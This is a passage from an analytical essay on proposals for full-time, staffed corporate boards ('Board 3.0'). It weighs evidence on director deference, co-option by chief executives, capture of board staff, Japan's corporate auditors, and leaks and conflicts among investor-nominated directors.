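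Longer hours could also make chief executives more candid, a possibility Adams and Ferreira don't consider. People tend to confide in someone they see every week, and a director who comes in every other month has little chance to earn that trust. A full-time director's presence may encourage the chief executive to speak openly, while the power that comes with it may discourage this. The fixed terms in Board 3.0, though, leave the new directors less time to build trust.

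### A board with two classes of director

Each member of an American board has one vote and owes the company the same duties. Suppose that three of eleven directors work full-time with a staff, and the board has to decide whether to close a factory. The three have visited it and spent a month questioning managers, while the other eight read a summary on the plane. The eight can't easily tell whether the three are right, so they ask a few polite questions and vote with them. After a year, the three begin to settle matters among themselves before the meeting to save time. Some of the eight stop preparing because nothing they say changes the result, and others start to oppose the three on principle.

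Gilson and Gordon accept part of this, although they propose an extra committee themselves. When they explain why the existing kind of board cannot simply grow to match bigger companies, they say that extra committees make better use of directors' time but can create silos within the board.

Deference does not obviously lead to worse decisions. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and each part-time director has a 60% chance of being right and each full-time director 75%. The table gives the chance that a majority of eleven directors gets it right. The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that the eight part-timers make their mistakes independently. This overstates their accuracy as a group, since they have all read the same papers.

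| Who is on the board and how it votes | Chance of the right decision |
|---|---|
| Eleven part-timers, each using their own judgement | 75% |
| Three full-timers who judge separately, and eight part-timers who defer to their majority | 84% |
| Three full-timers who judge separately, and eight part-timers who use their own judgement | 84% |
| Three full-timers who all follow one staff report, and eight part-timers who defer | 75% |
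| Three full-timers who all follow one staff report, and eight part-timers who use their own judgement | 79% |
| Three full-timers who all follow one staff report, and eight part-timers who stop preparing and guess | 68% |

If the full-time directors judge separately, the part-timers can defer to them without making the board's decisions worse. But three full-time directors who share the same analysts will often follow the same report, which in effect gives the board one well-informed opinion. If the part-timers defer to that opinion, the board decides no better than it would with no full-time directors. If they resent the full-timers, stop preparing and still insist on voting their own way, it decides worse. A company could guard against this by having two analysts write competing reports, or by asking the part-timers to record a view before they hear the full-timers' recommendation.

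Defenders of Board 3.0 can point out that boards already have committees whose members are better informed than the other directors. Nobody seems to think that these committees have ruined collegiality. Members of an audit committee know much more about the accounts than their colleagues, who mostly accept what the committee reports. *The Trouble With Too Much Board Oversight*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that in a sample of 40 large companies the audit, pay and nominating committees held 12 meetings a year between them in 2000 and 19 in 2011. Sandra Wijnberg, who chaired two audit committees, told the 2021 conference that the audit agenda had grown from compliance into the management of all the company's risks, including strategy, operations and staff. Many boards, she said, also have a committee on strategy and finance for questions the full board has no time for.

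This is a strong reply, but the existing split in expertise differs from the proposed one. On an ordinary board, members of the audit and pay committees rely on each other's knowledge of the accounts and bonuses, and all the directors work part-time for similar fees. Under Board 3.0, the conventional directors would still know more about compliance, but the new directors would earn far more and know more about the business, on which every director expects to have an opinion. An audit committee also mostly reports that the accounts are in order, which few colleagues want to dispute. A recommendation to sell a division is a judgement, and directors who accept it without understanding it have given up a good part of their job.

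Sharing the information more widely is an obvious remedy. Stephen Fraidin, the takeover lawyer, told the conference that managers used to resist putting hedge fund investors on their boards, in some cases because the newcomers would have an advantage over the other directors. He once persuaded a client to ask the hedge funds to make their research available to every director. The managers' concern for equality may have been a convenient reason to exclude likely critics, but Fraidin's proposal addressed it. Sharing the research does not give every director the same time to read it, however. Arthur Goldberg's plan handles this better because all the outside directors stay part-time and any of them can put questions to the staff.

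Lead directors raise a similar difficulty. Gilson wants a lead director to pass on what the chief executive says, which keeps the board equally informed if the lead director passes on everything. A full-time lead director with a staff would have more to pass on and more chances to leave something out.

The objection also assumes that collegial boards have candid discussions, and some don't. When Les Brun sorted boards into types at the conference, he described the collegial ones as those that get together now and then to congratulate themselves. Governance Intelligence, a trade publication, reports that a founding partner of a hedge fund felt an unspoken pressure to conform at his first meeting of one board. He now begins by talking to fellow directors about how respectful confrontation with managers can lead to good things. One anecdote from an investor who likes confrontation is weak evidence,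 but many people who have joined a committee will recognise the pressure he describes. Three directors who have done the work together and can produce the figures are harder to ignore than a lone dissenter, who can look eccentric, so a divided board may sometimes argue more frankly.

### Evidence from ordinary boards

Few staffed boards exist to compare, so researchers have studied boards that monitor more or have fewer executives, and both sides cite the results as indirect evidence.

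Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2010), in *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring*, studied companies in the S&P 1500, a broad American index, from 1998 to 2006. They called a board monitoring-intensive if most of its independent directors sat on at least two of the audit, pay and nominating committees. These boards were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor results, paid less excess compensation and oversaw more reliable earnings figures. But their companies made worse acquisitions, took longer to complete them and innovated less, as measured by research spending and patent quality. Their market value was also lower relative to their assets, especially at companies whose managers needed more advice.

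This result strongly supports critics of tough boards, and Faleye and colleagues explain part of it with an argument similar to Adams and Ferreira's. A chief executive takes risks on new products only if he believes the board will tolerate an expensive mistake, and intense monitoring can destroy that belief.

A simpler explanation is that the directors ran out of time. Someone who sits on two compliance committees and has another full-time job has few hours left to think about acquisitions. If so, full-time directors and a staff would help. But if the chief executives had become guarded or cautious, full-time directors and a staff would probably make the problem worse. The study can't separate the two explanations because it counts committee seats and doesn't measure hours, staff or what the chief executive told anyone. Companies also choose their committees, and troubled companies may have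 tightened oversight because of their troubles.

The measure would also give a misleading picture of Board 3.0. A board with ten independent directors and three committees of four has twelve committee seats to fill. If everyone shares the work, only two directors need to serve on two committees. If three of the ten become full-time strategists and take no committee seats, the other seven share the twelve, and five of them serve on two. That is half of the independent directors, one short of counting as monitoring-intensive, even though the change was meant to free time for strategy. A company adopting Board 3.0 would need to recruit more conventional directors to avoid overloading its existing ones.

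*Board and Shareholder Monitoring Effects on M&A Performance Extremeness* examined mergers and acquisitions from 1997 to 2006 and found that closer monitoring was associated with both smaller losses and smaller gains. Boards may have vetoed the boldest deals, good and bad. Or chief executives may have stopped proposing them, which would be closer to the loss of initiative that Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. Shareholders who own many companies might not welcome this trade-off, since large gains at some would offset losses at others.

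In *Who Monitors the Monitor?* (2008), Praveen Kumar and Shiva Sivaramakrishnan question the link between independence and tough monitoring. They use a theoretical model, without company data, in which directors dislike effort and depend to some degree on the chief executive. As directors become less dependent on him, they design better pay contracts for him but may monitor him less, so greater independence can lower the company's value. Adams and Ferreira, by contrast, assume that more independent directors monitor more. If Kumar and Sivaramakrishnan are right, a chief executive may have less to fear from independent directors than the silence argument implies. But their result depends on directors wanting to avoid the work, so it is little guide to a board that has hired people to do it.

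Research on boards with a single insider gives reformers more support. The share of S&P 500 companies with no employee on the board except the chief executive rose from 36% in 1999 to 75% in 2015, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Downside to Full Board Independence*. *Home Alone* (Zorn, Shropshire and colleagues, 2017) studied such companies. Its sample was 1,638 companies from 2003 to 2014, according to Wright State University's *Wright State business researchers contribute to study featured in Forbes* (2017), which reports that chief executives who were the only insider received on average $4.7 million, or 82%, more than company size, industry and similar factors would predict. Chief Executive's *Some Boards can be too Independent, Research Says* adds that these companies were 27% more likely to engage in financial misconduct and had 10% lower net income than those with more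 than one insider.

Reformers are probably right about the mechanism. If the finance chief sits on the board, the directors hear about the company from someone besides the chief executive. If she does not, her views reach them through him, with whatever errors or bias he adds, and according to the *MIT Sloan Management Review* article, inviting her to an occasional meeting is no substitute. The Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Dangers of lone insider boards* suggests that a chief executive's fellow executives may be the best check on him.

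But the companies were not assigned their boards at random. A domineering chief executive may prefer a board with no potential successor on it and may also be good at getting himself overpaid, in which case the lack of insiders did not cause the overpayment. The comparison also concerns executives rather than board staff. Executives know how the business runs from inside and hear doubts that nobody writes down, but they depend on the chief executive for their jobs, so they are cautious about what they tell the board. An analyst who answers to the directors can speak more freely but knows less, at least at first. Some companies could get part of the benefit without hiring anyone, by giving the finance chief a seat on the board.

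## Capture by the managers the board sits beside

Reformers expect analysts and full-time directors to speak to the board without the caution that executives show. Critics reply that they will soon become cautious too, because people who work every day in the managers' building come to need things from the managers and to see the company as the managers do. Critics call this capture.

A company could suffer from both capture and a second management, even though captured staff have too little influence over executives and a second management has too much. For example, an analyst who helped a division head write his plan in the spring has good reason to defend it to the directors in the autumn.

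Critics see several ways that managers could capture a staffed board. A full-time director depends on her fee and her next term, the staff depend on managers for data, money and perhaps their next job, and everyone picks up assumptions from the people they talk to. Each of these would produce different evidence. There are few staffed boards to examine, so the closest evidence comes from ordinary directors, internal auditors and Japan's corporate auditors.

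### A director who needs the job

Suppose that opposing the chief executive over an acquisition makes a director ten percentage points more likely to lose her next three-year term. Her expected loss is about 6% of a year's income, or three weeks' worth, if her board fee is a fifth of her income, and 30%, or nearly four months' worth, if it is all of her income. She might reduce the loss by finding other work, unless chief executives elsewhere have heard that she is difficult. Some directors would question a merger a little less to avoid such a loss, though few would knowingly approve a bad one.

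If capture worked this way, full-time directors would object less as their renewal approached and more in a term they could not renew. Directors who had opposed the chief executive would also lose their seats more often than colleagues with similar records. Outsiders can seldom check either prediction, because companies keep their minutes private and most board votes are unanimous.

Researchers can, however, see when each director joined. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, measure "co-option", the share of a board's members who joined after the current chief executive took office. They reason that the chief executive probably helped choose these directors, who may feel some loyalty in return even if they count as independent. In their sample of S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2010, which covers nearly 19,000 company-years, on average 69% of directors were independent and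 47% were co-opted.

Chief executives are normally more likely to lose their jobs after a bad year for the share price. Coles and colleagues found that this link weakened by almost two-thirds when co-option rose one standard deviation above its average, or about three more directors on a board of ten. On a fully co-opted board the link nearly disappeared. The same rise in co-option was associated with 7% higher pay for the chief executive, about $345,000 a year, but pay was no more closely tied to results. Capital spending was also 3% higher, though not when the researchers controlled for a company's industry instead of its own fixed characteristics.

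The share of independent directors explained very little of this. Independent directors appointed after the chief executive took office were associated with the same leniency as co-opted directors in general, while those appointed earlier were associated with lower pay and more dismissals after poor results. During a chief executive's tenure, the independent share of the board stayed near 69% while the co-opted share climbed. A company can therefore report the same degree of independence every year while its board becomes more lenient toward the chief executive.

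Companies often describe a dismissal as a retirement, so Coles and colleagues counted any chief executive who left before the age of 60 as forced out. This rule wrongly includes a 55-year-old who left for a better job and misses a 61-year-old whom the board fired. In the same regressions, boards that were more co-opted had more departures before 60 in years of average share performance, which one wouldn't expect if they were protecting their chief executives. Part of this may be arithmetic, since co-option builds up over a chief executive's tenure and a departure always comes at the end of it.

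Co-option might also reflect a long-serving and powerful chief executive, or directors too new to know much. To test these explanations, the researchers removed the part of co-option that the chief executive's tenure could predict, and separately did the same with the directors' average time on the board. They got similar results each time.

Their best test uses a change in stock exchange rules. In 2002 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short added new ones, who by definition joined under the sitting chief executive, so a reform meant to make boards more independent also made them more co-opted. At these companies the effect on pay was still clear, the effect on dismissals was only weakly significant, and the effect on investment was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The pay estimate is suspiciously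 large, since it implies that a fully co-opted board pays more than twice as much as one with no co-opted directors. Its direction is therefore more reliable than its size.

Adopting a staffed board can make a company more like these. Suppose a company with eleven directors, five of whom joined under the chief executive, adopts Board 3.0. If it adds three new directors, co-option rises from 45% to 57%. If they replace three directors who predate the chief executive, it rises to 73%. The chief executive would probably have a say in all three appointments, since the main version of the scheme leaves them to the usual process.

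Coles and colleagues studied part-time directors with modest fees. Full-time directors would have more to lose, but they would also have analysts, and the study can't show what a co-opted director does when she has good information of her own.

Other researchers have since used the same measure widely (Hasan and Miah, 2024, *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*), and not all of them find that co-option does harm. Ghafoor, Yousaf and Li (2024), in the working paper *Co-opted Boards and Corporate Cash Holdings*, found that companies hold more cash as co-option rises, and attribute this to managers' opportunism. But *The bright side of co-opted boards* links co-option to more innovation, on the grounds that managers take more risks on new products when a failure is less likely to end their careers. This fits Faleye and colleagues' finding that companies whose boards monitored them intensely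 innovated less. It is hard to tell from pay and dismissals alone whether a friendly board is captured or merely patient.

### What the staff need from managers

Most boards already rely on a company secretary or general counsel who, as Davis points out in *Closing the Information Gap*, answers to the executives the directors oversee. A few companies have changed this after a disaster. The insurer AIG appointed separate secretaries for the board and the company after the financial crisis, and BP expanded its board's secretariat after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The carmaker Nissan, whose board meetings under Carlos Ghosn had lasted 19 minutes on average, announced an office of the board. Davis, an outside adviser to Nissan's committee on improving governance, favours independent staff but concedes that they could still end up relying on management.

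Capture could happen without any pressure from the chief executive. Suppose a board analyst asks the operations department how often a product fails. The department sends the average for all its factories, which is accurate but hides the one factory with a serious problem. She learns about that factory only if somebody in operations likes her enough to mention it. To keep his goodwill, she will probably write about the problem in a way that doesn't embarrass him, and next time she may give him a week to fix it before she tells the directors.

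Budgets and offices are a cruder source of influence. Even if nobody decides to punish a small unit, the finance department can make its work unpleasant by querying its expenses or taking months to approve a replacement for someone who has left.

If the staff had become dependent in these ways, nearly every figure in their memos would come from managers. The directors would hear bad news first from regulators, journalists or the external auditor. The staff's budget would tend to shrink in the year after a critical report. Some analysts would leave for management jobs, having written their mildest memos in their last few months with the board.

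Internal auditors, who usually answer to the audit committee, are the closest comparison to board staff on job prospects. Some companies use the internal audit department as a training ground for managers. Chacko (2020), in *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, distinguishes auditors who work there briefly before being promoted to management elsewhere in the company from career auditors, who stay and rise within the department.

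An auditor who hopes to work for the finance chief next year may be reluctant to report a problem in the accounts this year. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* gives this reason for seeing a threat to independence when internal audit is used as a training ground for managers, citing Messier and colleagues (2011) and Christ and colleagues (2015). It identifies a second threat when a company already buys some of its internal auditing from an outside firm, because the in-house auditors may worry that managers will replace them with more of that firm's services. Board analysts would be in the same position at any company that uses consultants, as nearly every large one does.

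This research relates features of the audit department to the quality of the company's financial reports, using measures such as abnormal accruals, the part of reported profit that cash flows and the normal course of business don't explain. These measures are indirect evidence of what any auditor chose to leave out. Companies also choose whether to use the department as a training ground for managers, and those that do may differ in other ways. One legitimate reason to do so is that executives may listen more readily to an auditor who will soon be a colleague.

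Chacko treats the auditor's career path and the auditor's boss as separate variables, which is also the right approach for board staff. Having analysts report to the chair of the audit committee removes their dependence on managers as bosses, but they may still hope for a job from the finance chief.

The comparison with auditors probably understates the risk of capture for board staff. An auditor who finds an unauthorised payment has a document as evidence and professional standards to follow, whereas an analyst who doubts a strategy has only her opinion, which she can soften without lying.

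### Japan's corporate auditors

Japan has long had full-time overseers inside companies. In many Japanese companies, shareholders elect corporate auditors, or *kansayaku*, who oversee the directors and attend board meetings without a vote. A large listed company with this structure must have at least three auditors, at least half of them from outside the company and at least one working full-time.

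The Companies Act gives auditors protections that a designer of board staff might want. Auditors serve four-year terms, and dismissing one takes two-thirds of the shareholders' votes instead of a simple majority. The directors need the auditors' consent before they nominate a new one. The company must pay an auditor's expenses unless it can show that the expenses were unnecessary.

The full-time auditor is nonetheless usually a former employee of the company, often a senior one, and reports on people who were recently his colleagues or bosses. His assistants are usually company employees too. Some hold another post at the same time, and most can expect to return to an ordinary department, where managers will decide whether to promote them. The ministry's rules under the Companies Act require large companies to decide how to keep these assistants independent of the directors and how to ensure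 that they follow the auditors' instructions, which suggests that officials recognized the risk to the assistants' independence.

In 2011 the camera maker Olympus admitted to having hidden investment losses for many years. Hideo Yamada, one of the three former leaders who pleaded guilty, was its full-time corporate auditor when the scandal broke. As auditor he was responsible for detecting the concealment, which he had taken part in as a finance executive.

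One scandal can't show how often Japanese auditors fail, and Olympus is an extreme case because Yamada was implicated before he took the job. It does show that secure terms and protected expenses are no use if the company fills the post from among the people whose work the auditor is meant to check. Board analysts recruited from outside would start with fewer loyalties to managers, so the Japanese experience is a better guide to a board that borrows its staff from the finance department, which is the cheapest option and therefore quite likely. The comparison is also limited because a corporate auditor can't vote to remove the chief executive, so managers have less reason to win him over or listen to him.

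### Seeing the company as the managers do

Staff can be captured even if they need nothing from the managers. If staff and executives read the same reports and have lunch together, they may gradually agree about which risks are serious and which competitors are not worth worrying about. The staff's forecasts would then drift towards the executives' over the years and be wrong in the same direction. New analysts would notice problems that their experienced colleagues had stopped seeing. A company could test for this cheaply by having an outsider forecast a few of the same projects each year and comparing the results.

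Hill and Nili (2023), in *Independence Reconceived*, argue that the usual definition of independence misses this kind of deference. It covers financial and personal ties because the people who devised it worried about managers enriching themselves. But many disasters come from managers who sincerely want the company to grow and underrate the risk, and a director with no ties to them may still go along with their plans. About 85% of directors of public companies now count as independent, and Hill and Nili think a passive director can meet this standard far too easily.

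Their main example is the bank Wells Fargo, whose employees opened over 1.5 million bank accounts and 500,000 credit cards without customers' consent to meet sales targets. The bank paid $185 million in fines in 2016 and a further $3 billion later. Its lead independent director, Stephen Sanger, had been chairman and chief executive of the food company General Mills for thirteen years, and was very unlikely to have depended on his director's fee. The Federal Reserve nevertheless criticised him in a letter for apparently failing to get the other independent directors to demand answers and action from managers, even after he knew how serious the problems were.

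Sanger's career was typical of the people who oversee large companies. Stevelman and Haan, in *Boards in Information Governance*, say that keeping the board's workload small has let the same people sit on several large boards and has preserved an inner circle of mainly current and recently retired chief executives. These directors share the managers' outlook before their first meeting. Full-time directors with a different background could be an improvement, even if they later absorbed some of the managers' views. But a director who is in the building every day has more opportunity to absorb those views than one who comes six times a year.

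### Staff as the cure for capture

Some reformers argue instead that part-time boards are already captured, and that giving them a staff is the remedy. Nili and Kastiel make the fullest case in *Captured Boards* (2017). LexBlog's *How independent are independent directors* (2017) lists their reasons for thinking that formally independent directors depend on management in practice. They argue that outside directors get their information from managers and lack the time to analyse it. Most also know little about the industry when they join, and need several years to learn. Being poorly informed also encourages groupthink, which makes directors rely on management even more.

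Nili and Kastiel find a partial answer in the "super directors" whom activist hedge funds nominate and support with the fund's analysts. The Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Paper Explores Use of "Super Directors" to Improve Board Access to Information* (2017) explains that such a director can share the analysts' work with the whole board. But most companies never attract an activist, and a super director leaves after a few years, taking the expertise along. Companies may also withhold some information from a director whose fund has a conflict of interest.

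Nili and Kastiel therefore propose a "board suite", a permanent office that would request information from managers, check whether it was complete and summarise it for the directors. The office would preserve the board's knowledge when directors changed, and could take over some of the contact with shareholders. Gilson and Gordon diagnose a similar problem, and Shapira and colleagues' evidence on workload supports their diagnosis.

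This argument is strong on one part of the problem, since a board that knows nothing can't resist its managers, however brave its members are. But Coles and colleagues' results suggest that ignorance only partly explains capture. Independent directors who predated the chief executive were associated with tougher oversight than those who joined later, although both groups sat on the same boards and presumably received the same papers. Longer experience of the company may explain some of the difference, but the researchers' check on directors' time on the board makes this less likely.

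Wells Fargo's directors also had the relevant information. Hill and Nili cite a regulator's review which found that, since 2005, the board had received regular reports showing that sales violations were the largest category of internal ethics complaints. A board suite might usefully have pointed out that the complaints persisted year after year, but it could not have made the directors act.

Professional advisers do not guarantee that a board will resist capture either. A committee of independent directors at the mining company Southern Peru Copper had its own bankers and lawyers, but in 2011 a Delaware judge held that it "fell victim to a controlled mindset" and let the controlling shareholder dictate the terms of a merger. Standing up to a controlling shareholder is harder than standing up to a chief executive, but the committee had a single, well-defined task, which should have made its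 job easier.

Both sides can be right, and the net effect depends on how much staff add to the board's knowledge and how much dependence reduces its willingness to act. Suppose a part-time board discovers 20% of serious problems and acts on half of those, so that it deals with 10%. A staffed board that discovers 60% and also acts on half deals with 30%. If its full-time directors become so attached to their jobs that the board acts on only a quarter of the problems it discovers, it deals with 15%, still more than the part-time board. Shareholders are worse off with the staffed board only if the share it acts on falls by more than two-thirds, to below about 17%.

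In Coles and colleagues' study, the link between poor results and dismissal weakened by roughly two-thirds after a one-standard-deviation rise in co-option. That figure and the two-thirds fall considered here measure different things, so the study shows only that large falls can happen. Smaller losses also multiply. If the staff soften their reports so that the board learns of a third of the problems, and the board acts on 30% of those, it is back to acting on 10% of all problems and is also paying for an office. The directors may also feel safer than before because they believe somebody has checked.

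### Safeguards and their price

Reformers have an answer to each channel, and each answer costs something.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed term without renewal | A director's fear of losing the seat | Directors leave soon after they have learned the business |
| A budget fixed for several years by independent directors | Managers' control of the money | An idle office is hard to shrink |
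| Only independent directors hire, promote and dismiss staff | Managers' control of analysts' careers | Overloaded directors must manage employees |
| No job in management for some years afterwards | Analysts' hopes of such a job | Fewer candidates, who will want higher pay |
| Regular replacement of analysts | Shared assumptions | The office loses its memory and its contacts |

Fixed terms have a further drawback that their supporters don't seem to have noticed. Short terms give managers less time to win directors over, but they also mean that more directors will have joined under the current chief executive. Suppose he stays for eight years and the directors' terms end one at a time, at regular intervals. With ten-year terms, an average of 40% of these directors will have joined under him over those eight years. With five-year terms the average is 69%, and in his last three years the share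 is 100%.

How much this matters depends on whether co-option works through gratitude for the appointment or through years of working together. Coles and colleagues also tried a version of their measure that gives more weight to co-opted directors with longer service. If familiarity were the main cause, this version should have shown a stronger effect, but the effect was almost the same. The two versions are so closely correlated that it is hard to separate their effects, so this is only weak evidence against fixed terms. It is still a good reason to pay more attention to who chooses new directors than to when they leave.

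The same difficulty affects the rule that only independent directors may hire the staff. On the average board in the study, about half of the independent directors had joined after the chief executive took office. The stock exchanges reduced his direct role in nominations in 2002, but Coles and colleagues expected him to keep some influence, partly because he approves the list of candidates. A company could let the directors who joined before him hire the staff, as long as some are left. Otherwise it could involve shareholders, who might want loyalty in return.

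Reformers also disagree about how long directors should serve. The Mutual Fund Directors Forum reports that Nili and Kastiel suggested longer service as one way to make directors less dependent on managers for information. Hill and Nili include tenure limits among their remedies, because independent directors who serve together for a long time may lose their objectivity. Directors gain both knowledge and familiarity over time, so any limit that reduces familiarity also reduces knowledge. A permanent staff could preserve knowledge while directors served short terms, but the directors would then depend on the staff. Hill and Nili also mention appointing one director as a "contrarian" for a limited period. This costs almost nothing, though colleagues may learn to discount that director's objections because making them is part of the role.

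Bars on later employment are probably the most useful of these rules for staff, because an outsider can check whether a company has kept to them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act provides a precedent. It stops an accounting firm from auditing a company if the chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year. A one-year bar would be too short for an analyst, who could spend the year at a consultancy and then take the job she had been promised. A five-year bar would put off many good candidates, especially in fields with few experts, such as AI. It would also rule out a job at the company, which is the most natural next step for someone who has spent four years studying it. The board would have to offer her a career itself, which is difficult in an office of three people.

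## Capture by the investors who choose the directors

Directors who owe their seats to a large investor have little to fear from the chief executive. At the 2021 conference on Board 3.0, published in the Journal of Applied Corporate Finance, Edward Rock gave the example of Warren Buffett buying 10% or 15% of a company and joining its board. Rock said people may worry that Buffett will meddle, but nobody worries that the managers will capture him, because he has so much money at stake. Gilson and Kraakman wanted institutions to choose directors for much the same reason.

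But a director chosen by an investor has a new reason to please that investor, which decides whether she keeps her seat and, if she also works for it, controls her career. This does no harm while the investor wants what is good for the company, as Buffett, who tends to hold shares for decades, usually does. Critics say that most investors who seek board seats expect to sell sooner than he does, can profit from what the director learns, and lose little if the company harms its lenders, its workers or the public.

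### Whose interests the director serves

Most of the evidence is about activist hedge funds, which often own only about 5% of a company when they win seats on its board. *The Agency Cost of Activism* (Coffee, 2017) cites two estimates of how long the typical activist then keeps its shares, 266 days and 369 days. Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, admits that people would probably class him as a sceptic about activism.

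A short holding period can make a director short-sighted when investors don't know about the company's plans. If a company announces a factory that will pay off in four years, and investors believe in it, the share price rises at once and the fund can sell at a profit long before the factory opens. But a fund that expects to leave within a year gains nothing from a good strategy that stays secret, so its director has a reason to push for something that raises the price now, such as selling a division. Board 3.0 is meant largely for companies with such secrets, where an impatient nominator would do the most damage.

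The Strategic Management Society's *Activist Board Members Can Be a Boon for Shareholders* describes research that found activist directors brought shareholders immediate benefits but seemed to make executives less willing to invest for the long term. By contrast, the Chazen Institute's *When a Proxy Fight Ends in a Settlement* summarises a study in which companies that changed their boards to satisfy an activist later had higher share prices, valuations and payouts, and more turnover of chief executives. One of that study's researchers, Lucian Bebchuk, has long argued for giving shareholders more power. Economists still disagree about whether the gains last, partly because activists pick companies whose shares have done badly, and some would have recovered anyway.

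Other people can lose even when shareholders gain. In a study Coffee cites, the bonds of companies targeted by activists lost 3.9% around the announcement and another 4.5% over the following year, relative to normal returns. Much of this loss may be a transfer to shareholders, since a company that borrows more to pay them becomes a riskier debtor. In 2017 the hedge fund Elliott Management pressed the electricity producer NRG Energy to sell its wind and solar assets, and NRG eventually agreed.

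An ordinary board might have made the same decision, because ordinary directors answer to shareholders too. To blame the nominator, critics must show that directors with ties to an investor behave worse than other directors. Research described by the Strategic Management Society supports them, since it found the most harm to outsiders, such as employees and communities, when the activist's director worked for the activist.

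Other shareholders have little say in which directors activist investors place on boards. Activists won a record 131 board seats in 2016, 95% of them through private settlements with the company, without a contested vote. Chief executives have reason to settle because they may lose their jobs if they lose a vote. The three largest index fund managers, which together hold about 18% of the shares in S&P 500 companies, complain that these settlements exclude them.

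### Do investors' directors leak?

Coffee, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *Activist Directors and Agency Costs*, looked for signs that directors pass on confidential information. They collected 475 settlements from 2000 to 2015 in which a company gave an activist access to its boardroom. In about 70% of them, at least one of the new directors worked for the activist.

They then examined about 635,000 Form 8-K filings by 7,799 companies. An American company must file this form within four business days of an important event, such as a major contract or a director's departure. For each filing, they measured leakage, the percentage of the share price's movement over the five trading days ending on the filing day that had happened by the day before. If a share closed at $10 five days before the filing, $11 the day before and $12 on the day, leakage was 50%. They compared filings from 21 to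 120 days before the new director arrived with filings from 21 to 120 days after, then compared the change with that at similar companies.

In the main estimate, leakage rose by 7.5 percentage points more at the companies with new directors. A second estimate, which excludes every filing where the price had moved the wrong way or overshot, gives a rise of 25 points. The study's abstract gives only the 25-point figure. A third estimate compares the companies with others that activists had targeted without reaching a settlement.

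| Settlements | Main estimate | Wrong-way and overshooting moves dropped | Compared with other activist targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.5 | 25.4 | 11.0 |
| Activist is a hedge fund | 9.9 | 27.0 | 13.6 |
| Activist is another kind of investor | −2.3 | 22.4 | 0.3 |
| At least one new director works for the activist | 7.6 | 24.1 | 11.0 |
| No new director works for the activist | 7.3 | 29.1 | 11.0 |
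| No rule on sharing information | 11.1 | 49.9 | 10.1 |
| A rule on sharing information | 6.3 | 4.5 | 14.3 |

All three estimates for the whole group are statistically significant. The claims about who is responsible have much weaker support. Coffee and colleagues say that directors who work for the activist drive the effect, because only those directors' figures are reliably significant. But the figures for other directors are almost the same or higher, and they miss significance mainly because there are fewer cases. The difference between the two groups is not significant in a direct test. Neither is the difference between hedge funds and other activists, although their main estimates are far apart. The estimated benefit of a rule on sharing information is large in one column and reversed in another.

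The measure is also less clear than its name suggests. If a share price moved purely at random, about 80% of the movement would come before the filing day on average, because four of the five daily changes do. The measure therefore rises when news leaks early, but also when a filing contains less news. Coffee and colleagues reduced this problem by matching companies on the kinds of events they reported and giving more weight to larger price movements. Kamar (2017), in *Comments on Coffee, Jackson, Mitts & Bishop, "Activist Directors and Agency Costs"*, suggested studying only the filings that moved the price substantially, which would have dealt with the problem better.

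Kamar, a law professor at Tel Aviv University, commented on a draft and noticed that the companies with new directors had started with less leakage than the others. In the draft's figures, their leakage began 14 to 17 points lower and then rose by 21 to 26 points, so about two-thirds of the rise only closed the gap. He also asked why leakage had fallen in the six months before the appointments. The published article keeps the estimate of 25 points and reports that leakage had followed parallel trends in the two groups beforehand. This makes the comparison more credible but doesn't explain the low starting point.

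Bebchuk and the finance scholar Alon Brav objected that an activist's arrival causes upheaval, which might produce leaks whoever sits on the board. Coffee and colleagues used other activist targets as a comparison, but they also looked at only the companies that settled, comparing the months between the activist's announcement and the director's arrival with the months after the director arrived. In those companies, leakage rose from 67% to 72%. This is probably the fairest estimate of the effect, and it is much smaller than the one in the abstract. The effect is also not statistically significant when the comparison covers a full year on either side of the appointment.

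Other evidence suggests that traders expect leaks. Market makers set wider gaps between their buying and selling prices after an activist's director joined the board, as they do when they fear dealing with someone better informed. Trading also increased in share options due to expire soon after an unscheduled filing. This is hard to explain by vague gossip, because a buyer needs to know roughly when the news will come. The share price rose by 4.2% on average when no new director worked for the activist and by about 2% when one did.

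Coffee and colleagues suggest that other hedge funds may keep supporting the activist in return for information, though they accuse no specific person of breaking the law. Kamar replied that nobody had identified the traders, who might even be the company's existing directors, and that an activist would have little reason to give its allies valuable tips if they would support it anyway.

### What Delaware law requires

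In Delaware a director owes her duties to the company and all its shareholders, whoever nominated her. In 2013 the Delaware Court of Chancery applied this rule to venture capital in a case about Trados, a translation software company. Venture capital funds had bought preferred shares in Trados, which entitled them to the first $57.9 million from any sale of the company. In 2005 the board sold it for $60 million. A bonus plan that the board had adopted for such a sale gave executives $7.8 million, and the funds took the other $52.2 million. The ordinary shareholders, who would have received $2.1 million without the bonuses, got nothing.

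Three of the seven directors worked for the funds. The judge, Travis Laster, found that they had a conflict of interest because they owed loyalty both to their funds, which wanted to sell, and to Trados. He held that the duty to Trados meant seeking the most value for its ordinary shareholders, who own whatever is left once everyone with a fixed claim has been paid. Counting the executives and a director with business ties to one of the funds, six of the seven were not independent, so the directors had to prove that the sale was fair. Their procedure was poor because they had not formed an independent committee or asked the ordinary shareholders to vote separately. They still won because the ordinary shares had been worth nothing before the sale. The funds' claim grew every year through unpaid dividends, and Trados was unlikely ever to outgrow it.

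Suppose, as a simplified example, that the funds hold preferred shares entitling them to the first $58 million, and a buyer offers $60 million for the company. If the company carries on instead, it is equally likely to be worth $100 million or $25 million, an average of $62.5 million. Carrying on is better for the company as a whole, and it raises the ordinary shareholders' average payoff from $2 million to $21 million. But it cuts the funds' average payoff from $58 million to $41.5 million, so a director who puts the funds' interests first will vote to sell.

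Trados shows that a director chosen by a fund owes the same duty as any other director. Venture investors' directors are not always in conflict, because a fund and the ordinary shareholders often want the same thing. The case also shows how little the rule affects everyday business, since it took eight years to reach a judgment on a sale with an obvious loser. If an investor has two of its people on a board of eleven, courts will normally presume that the majority acted properly, and nobody can sue over a research project that the board quietly decided not to fund.

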